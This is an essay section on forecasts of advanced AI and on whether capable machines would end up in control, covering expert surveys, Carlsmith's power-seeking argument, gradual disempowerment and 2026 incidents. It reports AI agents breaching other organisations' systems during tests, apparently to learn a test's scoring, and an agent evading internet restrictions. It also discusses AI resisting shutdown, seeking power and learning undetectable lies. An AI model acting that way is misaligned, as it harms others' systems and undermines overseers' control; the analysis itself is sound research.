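The heads of the AI companies sound more certain that the feedback has begun. Dario Amodei wrote in September that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, and called for a slowdown. His co-founder Sam McCandlish was more cautious. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also pointed to METR's conclusion that AI working alone could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models. OpenAI says people are still central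 to its research.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July 2026 models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In November, Cotra said that, from her reading, the company had crossed it.

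A twofold speed-up is good evidence that AI now helps to build AI, but much weaker evidence for the runaway growth in *AI 2027*. A one-off doubling of the pace would only halve the waiting time, while runaway growth requires the multiplier to keep rising as the remaining problems get harder. METR saw no evidence of obstacles that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the 11 weeks.

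## What do experts and forecasters expect now, and why do their dates differ by decades?

Most people who give dates for advanced AI do not use a formal model. Several organisations survey them, and the median date in the latest surveys ranges from 2028 to 2098, depending on who answered and what they were asked.

| Who answered, and when | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
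| AI researchers, December 2024 | Full automation of labour: machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Its superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
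| About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | "First general AI system", a harder test | October 2032 |

The figures for AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run its survey four times. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent the latest round to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed the answers of 1,580. It published the results in September 2026, but the answers are from December 2024, before GPT-5 was released. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. In that round, Grace and colleagues found dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

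### Why 2050 is not an even chance by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute also asked when this would happen if it did. The median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Because these dates assume that it does happen, they don't show that experts expect AGI by 2050.

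The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. To find the year with an even chance overall, one needs the conditional probability *c* for which

0.8 × *c* = 0.5

so *c* is 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, and if the chance rises evenly from 2050 to 2065, it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so their 2047 is a 40% date too.

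This conversion is approximate because the expert with the middle probability may not be the one with the middle date. Suppose three forecasters give chances of 90%, 80% and 30% that AGI arrives before 2100, and chances of 30%, 90% and 50% that it comes by 2050 if it arrives at all. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But multiplying each forecaster's two answers gives 27%, 72% and 15%, and the median of those is 27%. Calculating the exact figure would require the experts' individual answers.

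The panel's date is also a forecast of what panellists will say, so it will be later than the system's arrival if they are slow to admit that the system meets the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute has itself confused a forecast of panellists' answers with a forecast of events, as a reader's comment on its *Introducing LEAP* describes. Its first report treated 23% as the chance that AI would progress rapidly by 2030, when the average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say this scenario was the closest match. An expert could predict that share and still be certain that most of the panel would choose a slower scenario. The Institute corrected the wording after criticism from readers, apparently including titotal.

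AI Impacts' dates are also conditional, because Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Anyone who thinks a war or a long ban on AI research could cause such a disruption should expect HLMI somewhat later than the researchers estimated.

### Different events

Under a loose definition, many researchers expect AGI soon. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, as reported by Playtech.ro, 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, more than a decade before the 2042 date for HLMI.

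One person's forecast date can differ by a decade depending on the event being forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance by 2034. He also gives an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later. Adding the two medians puts that second event at roughly 2044, though medians do not add exactly. A newspaper could quote either year as his forecast for AI and office work.

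The Institute's experts also seem to expect very large effects from AI that would not pass their own test for AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture, a "technology of the millennium" on the scale they used. Their median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. The comparison is rough because it sets an average against medians, but it suggests that experts who give late dates for AGI may still expect AI to change a lot before then.

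Definitions don't explain all of the differences. HLMI looks harder to achieve than the Institute's AGI, which doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than people. Yet AI researchers expect HLMI in 2042, while the panel's overall date for AGI is about 2057. Requiring a majority of panellists to agree may account for a few years of the gap. The rest is probably because the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists.

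### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. It asks a random half of respondents how many years it will take for an event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It gives the others fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asks how likely the event is to happen within each. If respondents had settled beliefs, both versions should produce about the same curve.

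*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the raw survey answers from 2023. The table shows some of the medians.

| Event | Asked for a number of years | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% likely in 20 years | 30% likely in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | 10% likely in 40 years, 50% in 70 years | 2% likely in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

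The 50% date for HLMI is therefore 2043 or 2063, depending only on how AI Impacts asked the question. Sarma and colleagues say that such framing effects can move a date by 10 to 15 years, but these raw medians differ by 20. Framing also affects forecasts for a job as ordinary as shop assistant. People who gave probabilities had a median estimate of a 50% chance that machines could do that job by 2043, but about 85% of those who gave years put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

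The published date of 2047 combines both versions. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's three answers, then averaged the probabilities for each year. The average reaches 50% in 2047. The middle researcher's date is different because a few high probabilities can raise an average a lot. If three people give chances of 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% but the median is 10%.

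Adamczewski used medians instead of averages and combined the questions on tasks and occupations. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had very little confidence that medians were better, and only moderate confidence in combining the two questions. Still, his method moved the headline date by 26 years using the same answers. His advice to quote a range rather than one year seems sound whichever method is right.

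### Tasks and occupations

The strangest result in these surveys is the gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour, which was 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. An occupation consists of tasks, including deciding what to do next and fitting the parts of the work together. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do.

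If anything, full automation should come before HLMI. It requires only that suitable machines *could be built*, while HLMI requires machines that can already do the work. HLMI also covers tasks that nobody does for a living. Yet the researchers' answers put full automation more than half a century after HLMI. On this point, the blogger thezvi was right to describe the 2023 round as "full of contradictions" in *AI Impacts Survey*.

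Portfolio reports that the latest survey's researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and questions may be part of the reason. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the question was only about feasibility. Differences between respondents cannot explain the gap either, because AI Impacts assigns questions at random. The contradiction is therefore between groups of researchers, and not necessarily within any one person's answers.

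The most plausible explanation is that people imagine different things when they read the two questions. "Task" may suggest something short and well defined, such as translating a page, which AI already does well. "Occupation" may suggest the whole job of a surgeon or a head teacher, including its responsibilities and awkward cases. A researcher who pictures whole jobs may notice obstacles that one who pictures tasks overlooks. Such obstacles can matter a lot. In software development, AI tools have increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software.

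The pattern of answers gives this some support. Adamczewski found that when researchers gave the chances of full automation by 2080 and by 2100, one large cluster answered near 0% and another near 100%. The answers on HLMI did not split like this. The cluster near 0% keeps the average low for centuries, so under the original method full automation does not become 80% likely until 2843. Few researchers can have expected a date near that, and 2116 is also mostly a compromise between two groups who disagreed completely. Some of them may have understood the question differently, although a real disagreement could produce the same pattern.

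So the gap shows that the answers are incoherent if the researchers took AI Impacts' questions as written, but they may have been responding to a real difference between doing tasks and doing jobs. Either way, at least one of the two dates is a poor guide to when machines will be able to do all human work, and the survey cannot show which. Adamczewski found that the earlier date, for HLMI, had received far more coverage, and AI Impacts contributed to this. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) announced the 2059 date for HLMI and admitted to "biasedly" leaving out the answers on full automation.

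### Who answers

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, compared with 15% in 2023. A low response rate distorts results most if people with unusual views are more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists precautions against this, including paying respondents and giving the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also reports that about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end.

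People worried about AI do not seem to have skewed the 2023 results on risk. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median was the same among those who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. In the 2024 round, the median rose to 10%, according to Portfolio. The 2023 comparison does not show that the forecast dates are unbiased.

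The known gaps in the sample probably make the dates later than a representative sample would give, if they have any effect. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person and expected HLMI earlier. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Field and colleagues found company researchers less sceptical of explosive progress than researchers in universities. But company staff have more to gain from believing that AGI is near, so including more of them might make the average date earlier without making it more accurate.

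### The same question, different answers

AI researchers disagree widely even when they are asked exactly the same question, so changing the definition or wording would not reconcile their answers. In 2023, one group estimated the chance of HLMI within 20 years. The median estimate was 30%, but 15% of the group said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more. For HLMI within 40 years, 15% said 10% or less and 15% said 95% or more.

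Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who follows a single expert, even a careful one, will therefore see a much narrower range of possibilities than the field considers reasonable.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which appears to describe the same interviews as Field and colleagues, reports that participants used terms such as "takeoff" and "recursive improvement" in similar ways. They also imagined similar steps, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research, and eventually runs whole projects that would take a person more than 40 hours. But they disagreed greatly about when this would happen and how fast.

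Forecasters' dates differ partly because they interpret today's progress differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree about how much a high benchmark score implies about the rest of the economy. Researchers also disagree about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, and next year's benchmark results will not settle either dispute. In the Cybernews poll, 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough and 19% thought existing methods would do.

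### How the dates have moved

AI researchers have moved their date for HLMI earlier in every round of the survey.

| Answers collected in | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Nearly all of the change in the forecasts came after the summer of 2022, with the largest shift in the year after ChatGPT's release. The forecast date for full automation moved even further, from 2164 in 2022 to 2098 in 2024. AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, so the rounds before and after are not perfectly comparable.

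Metaculus forecasters moved further still. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecasters' dates for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five, even for a version of the question that includes a robotics test. But ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reported in March that the site's date for "strong" AGI had moved later, to around November 2033, although the article's headline puts AGI three years away. By July the date had moved earlier, to October 2032. The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates in both directions.

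The forecasts that have shifted towards earlier dates are much less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest. They argue that the shift is a stronger signal because it appears across "multiple independent forecasting approaches", namely surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But everyone involved saw ChatGPT, and ABC Money attributes a later shift towards earlier dates to OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Ajeya Cotra revised the date from her model partly in response to the same news. AI Impacts links to its previous surveys in the invitation, so respondents can look up their colleagues' earlier answers.

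A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*, averaging them is only as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. With four forecasts and no correlation, this is four. If the correlation is 0.8, it is 4/3.4, or about 1.2, so the last three forecasts together add very little. Nobody has measured the correlation for dates of AGI, and 0.8 is only an illustration, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

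A shared reaction can still be reasonable. ChatGPT was evidence of what language models could do, and ignoring it would have made people worse forecasters. Forecasting models based on computing power also use some data that don't depend on opinion, such as chip prices. The agreement is good evidence that recent progress surprised almost everyone, but much weaker evidence that the new dates are right. Forecasters may all have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same chatbots, and another survey would not reveal the mistake.

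The researchers' dates have steadily moved earlier, which suggests that they are adjusting too slowly, because anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next year has good reason to choose it now. Extending the trend would be a mistake, though. The HLMI date moved 17 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2024. At that pace it would now be before 2030, but that forecast would be based entirely on how quickly researchers change their minds. Individuals have not all moved in the same direction either. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, then asked them again nine months later, the average rose slightly. About 15% had raised their forecast by more than one level on the ten-level scale, but 11% had lowered theirs by as much.

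## Would highly capable machines end up in control?

Even if the forecast dates for AGI and HLMI are right, people might keep the power to overrule the machines. Writers on AI risk have given reasons to expect that people will lose it, either because machines seize it or because people gradually hand it over.

### Six steps to a seizure of power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the argument that AI will seize power into six steps and gives each one a probability. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. He calls them APS systems, but *strategic agents* is easier to remember. They don't have to be good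 at everything, so they could arrive well before AGI.

Power helps with almost any goal. An agent whose only aim is to win customers can win more with more money and computers, and none if somebody switches it off. It may therefore try to acquire money and computers and to avoid being switched off, even though nobody told it to. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the cleanup.

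| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build strategic agents at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents in use do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
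| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% estimate that people can build strategic agents was a forecast of AI progress, based partly on other research at Open Philanthropy. He thought companies would then want to build them because many valuable tasks seem to require planning, but he gave a 20% chance that collections of narrower programs could do those tasks instead. People could be strongly tempted to use a capable but untrustworthy agent. Carlsmith imagines very intelligent chimpanzees that can design vaccines, win elections and make fortunes for their employers, but would sometimes seize power given the chance. Some people would employ them anyway, and those who refused would lose their elections and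 fall behind their competitors.

Carlsmith found it much harder to judge how difficult it would be to build trustworthy agents. Developers train AI by rewarding good behaviour, without directly choosing or understanding the goals that produce it. An agent may therefore behave well in every test and badly in a situation nobody tested. It may also behave well only because it recognises the test. But he thought that penalising visible power-seeking during training might remove much of the problem, and that regulation, liability and bad publicity would discourage companies from releasing agents they had doubts about.

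People might also stop the agents in time. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith expected smaller failures, or *warning shots*, to come first and prompt a response. Even agents that did a trillion dollars of damage might not gain lasting power, because they would need things like money, computers, factories or human helpers, and people would be defending themselves with AI of their own.

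In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his total to more than 10%, without a new figure for each step. Small increases in the first five probabilities, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would double the total to about 10%, and few people could explain why a step should be given 46% rather than 40%.

Progress in AI since 2021 has mostly made it more likely that people can build strategic agents. If that were certain and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's original total would rise only to about 8%. Most of his doubt was about control, and the steps on trustworthy agents, trillion-dollar damage and whether that damage grows into a permanent loss of power together cut the total by a factor of almost ten. People who argue that machines will soon take over because AGI is near skip these steps.

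### The trouble with multiplying

Small differences in confidence at each step of a chain like this can change the total a great deal. Six steps at 70% each give 0.7⁶, or 12%, while six at 90% give 0.9⁶, or 53%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his steps, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Critics of long chains argue that they can make almost anything look unlikely. People hesitate to give any step 99%, so each extra step pulls the total down. They may also forget that the steps are related. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 50% chance. Any one step then has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all six happen is

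(0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶) / 2 = 27%

That is more than twice the 12% from multiplying six probabilities of 70%. A forecaster can still get the right answer by multiplying, but only if she becomes more confident of each step after imagining that the earlier ones have happened, which most people find difficult.

A chain also covers only one route to the conclusion. Developers might release a dangerous agent by accident or build one out of curiosity, and an AI system that lacks some of the three abilities on Carlsmith's list might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for seizures of power that do not fit every step.

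He replies to the other criticisms that an argument with fewer steps may need just as many things to be true without stating them. He also wrote a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also worried that his estimate might be too high, because the argument depends on a very specific story, and specific stories about the future are usually wrong. In addition, most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

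The total therefore deserves little weight, but the steps help show where people disagree. Two people who arrive at 2% and 30% can compare their answers at each step and find out whether they disagree about engineering or about politics. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) makes the steps easier to investigate by restating them as narrower claims, such as the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

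### Losing control without a fight

Carlsmith's figure leaves out any route in which AI systems never seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one, starting with why economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people today. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Another is that they depend on human work. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this dependence protects them, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. An economy that ignored people would lose its customers and its workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of output for over a century.

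If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, that protection would weaken. People would lose influence as workers and, once their wages fell, as customers. A government that raised most of its money from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies could use their growing wealth to sway politicians and the public against laws that protected human jobs. Losing economic power would thus make it harder for people to defend their political power, and vice versa.

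This could happen without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps a person checking every decision may lose business to a faster rival. An employer can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, but a human expert takes years to train. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes when they hire people, and few comparable costs when they use AI. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, and companies may stop offering that training, which leaves fewer people able to do the work. This is how the car insurer that stopped training assessors lost its practical power to refuse.

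In the milder of two scenarios that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford basic necessities. Even the milder scenario would be machine dominance if people could no longer change the economy's direction.

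The six core claims of *Gradual Disempowerment* have no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts. They also depend on AI replacing people in almost everything, rather than making people more productive. The evidence for that is mixed so far. For example, software developers who use AI produce far more code, but still need people to turn it into finished products.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that the people in such stories hardly fight back. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of *technological determinism*, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. They describe many feedback loops, but in all of them one loss leads to another. Jedlička expects some loops to work the other way, with people organising against AI and slowing its spread. He borrows the historian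 Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

Jedlička also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before any such AI exists, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank. He calls this a *social singularity*. If he is right, forecasts that extend today's trends smoothly towards human irrelevance will probably be wrong about how events unfold.

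His criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They expect people to try to protect their position through the state and culture, and companies to use their wealth to resist. The disagreement is over who would win. Conflict makes a gradual, unnoticed loss of control less likely, but it does not guarantee that people stay in charge. For example, a government that feared a rival's AI might give its own AI more authority.

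The argument from competition also has a gap, because keeping people in charge puts a firm at a disadvantage only if its rivals are free to do without them. Medicare, for example, pays for a scan only if a physician does the final reading, so American hospitals cannot save much by dismissing their radiologists. This rule protects human authority because it binds every hospital. A similar rule would be much harder to enforce between countries, especially in military matters.

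### Can institutions keep control?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control even as AI becomes much more capable. They distinguish intelligence from power. A system may be excellent at finance and still be unable to move money if nobody has given it access to an account. On this view, control depends mainly on what organisations allow their systems to do, and organisations already have methods for managing that.

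Auditors can examine what an AI system has done, and monitoring can reveal trouble while it runs. A *circuit breaker* halts the system when its activity passes a set limit, much as a stock exchange suspends trading after a sudden fall. A *fail-safe* leaves it in a harmless state when something breaks. Under *least privilege*, a program gets only the access it needs for its task. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. An essay on the legal site Jotwell likewise concludes that people can control AI "through normal order" without treating it as something entirely new.

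These methods would make a seizure of power harder. An agent without money or an account cannot easily rent more computers, for example. But the methods only work if organisations keep using them even when they are expensive, and Carlsmith's chimpanzee example illustrates why some might not.

The methods give less protection against a gradual handover. A company that lets its AI approve larger and larger payments because this is profitable is still following the rule of least privilege, since it has decided that the task requires more access. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for inferring too quickly that AI resembles earlier technologies because its effects will arrive gradually. The criticism seems right, because the handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe is also gradual.

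The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan appears to accept that AI could take over most of the decisions made by someone like Tim Cook, Apple's long-serving head. People would still be in control if Apple's directors could reverse those decisions. But if nobody at the company still understood the business well enough to do so, the directors would have only a formal power to object.

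The two sides therefore agree that change may be slow, but disagree about what makes institutions serve people. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on laws and organisations that people can maintain. Kulveit and colleagues think those laws and organisations serve people largely because they need human labour. Pensioners are some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Rich democracies spend heavily on them even though they no longer work, partly because they vote. But workers who expect to be old one day also support pensioners.

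States funded mainly by oil are a closer comparison, because their rulers can raise money without taxing the public much. Many are autocracies, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. Norway, however, was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a large change in how a government is funded. But Norway still needs its people to work, so its example only partly shows what would happen in a country that didn't need human workers.

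### Extinction and dominance are different events

Most published probabilities of an AI disaster concern extinction. In the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and specialists, the median AI expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 6% for specialists and 1% for superforecasters for extinction from any cause. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so the gap between the groups may partly reflect how dangerous each thinks the world is in general.

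Estimates of such small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is worded. According to a reader who quoted the full study, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, but nobody had measured how much less. The experts may also have been unusually worried about AI. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where such worry is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

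The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in which people worried about AI and sceptics worked together to find out why they disagree so much. In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They read background material, debated online and by video call, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

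The debate hardly changed their estimates. The median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

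Different expectations for the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. One of the most informative questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Based on participants' answers, settling it would, on average, narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Rosenberg and colleagues found deeper differences in how people reasoned. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Both reference classes were reasonable, and eight weeks of argument gave neither side a reason to abandon its own. Similar projects in science do not reliably produce agreement either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from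 the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute came close to asking when machines would dominate. Participants named the year, if any, in which they expected to agree that AI had replaced people as the main force deciding the future and had at least as much power over people as people had over other animals and plants in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The groups disagreed this much about when AI would gain power even though both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100.

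The institute said that the sceptics' long delay needed more research. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that many tasks would still require people. A reader found the question unclear, because it might include people who follow AI advisers that truly represent their interests, or people who gradually turn themselves into machines. The two dates show how much people can disagree about control even when they agree about what machines will be able to do. They don't measure expert opinion, because there were only 22 participants and the organisers chose them for their disagreement.

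Neither group's estimate of existential catastrophe measures the chance that machines will dominate. Rosenberg and colleagues defined a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. A world where billions of people lived comfortably but could no longer overrule their machines would not meet that definition. AI could also cause extinction without ruling anyone, for instance if terrorists used it to design a virus. So a forecaster can give extinction a 1% chance and dominance a 50% chance without contradiction.

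The two groups were much closer on a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the death of half the population and very low human well-being. The worried group gave these a 40% chance in total and the sceptics 30%. The word "sceptic" may be misleading, since many of them thought even their own low estimates of catastrophe were worryingly high.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

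Some of the warning shots that Carlsmith expected have now happened, with AI systems acting outside their authority on other people's computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably keep capable agents within the limits they set, but weaker evidence that agents seek lasting power. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and thought its main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring system worked. The agents also caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage. The incidents are a stronger reason to expect that AI systems will misbehave in use than to expect that people will be unable to stop them.

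OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it announced a wider pause after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It later shelved a model planned for release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests. These decisions show that people could still stop, and that at least one developer would do so even to its own disadvantage. They are also examples of the resistance that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios.

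However, OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had probably carried out the July attack, and people can only shut a system down once they know it needs shutting down. Delaying a new product is also easier than withdrawing one that hospitals, banks or armies already depend on. The pauses are therefore much better evidence about control over AI in development than over AI in wide use.

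Societies have acted on some warnings and failed to act adequately on others. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps by more than they should have. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse. He also warns that a response may hide a fault without fixing it. If developers penalise an AI system every time they catch it lying, they may teach it to tell only lies that they cannot detect. Fewer incidents could therefore mean that the systems had become safer or that they had become better at avoiding detection.

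The sceptics in Rosenberg's study had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views more than theory did. By that standard, they should now be somewhat more worried. But the pauses in the same few months also give some support to people who expect society to respond to danger.

Other evidence bears on a gradual handover. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, although "led" suggests it was in charge, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure measures how much work people have delegated, and it would be the same whether supervisors studied each result and rejected many or approved everything unread. To judge whether control is passing to Claude, an outsider would also need to know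 how often Anthropic's staff overrule it and how much the work would slow down if they took over from Claude.

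## How can a reader test a long-range AI prediction?

A prediction such as "machines will run the world by 2035" has a deadline, unlike Butler's and Turing's, but two people could watch events until 2035 and still disagree about whether it had come true. Seven steps can turn a prediction like this into one that a reader can check, and none requires technical knowledge of AI.

### 1. Reword it until a stranger could settle it

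A prediction passes the *clairvoyance test* if someone who could see the future could say whether it comes true without asking what the words mean. Tetlock and colleagues admit that some of their questions failed it. They asked which countries would officially declare themselves nuclear powers, but India had exploded a bomb in 1974 without making such a declaration. Counting India as a declared power from 1988 would hardly have changed the five-year scores, but counting a disputed shift in the border between China and India as a real change would have worsened the 25-year border scores from 0.15 to 0.17.

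"Machines will run the world" fails the test because both "run" and "the world" are too vague to check. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) includes a question on a similar subject with thresholds that a stranger could check. The answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in a country do at least one of several things, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The length of the freeze matters because officials would probably lift a mistaken one much sooner if they could. But a harsh government might choose to leave it in place, so a yes would not prove that people had lost control.

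A version for 2035 needs one threshold for the decisions that machines make and another for people's power to overrule them. It might read:

> By 31 December 2035, in countries that together produce more than half of the world's economic output, AI systems will make more than half of the decisions in at least four of these five fields: interest rates, arrests, military strikes, hiring and the design of new AI systems. In those fields, the organisations responsible could not return the decisions to people within 90 days without stopping more than half of their normal work.

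This still needs a rule for decisions that a person approves without reading. Auditors could mix deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones. If the staff approved more than half of the bad ones, the decisions would count as the machine's. Regulators could test the 90-day limit with drills. The people betting on the prediction could name a panel in advance to settle anything still unclear.

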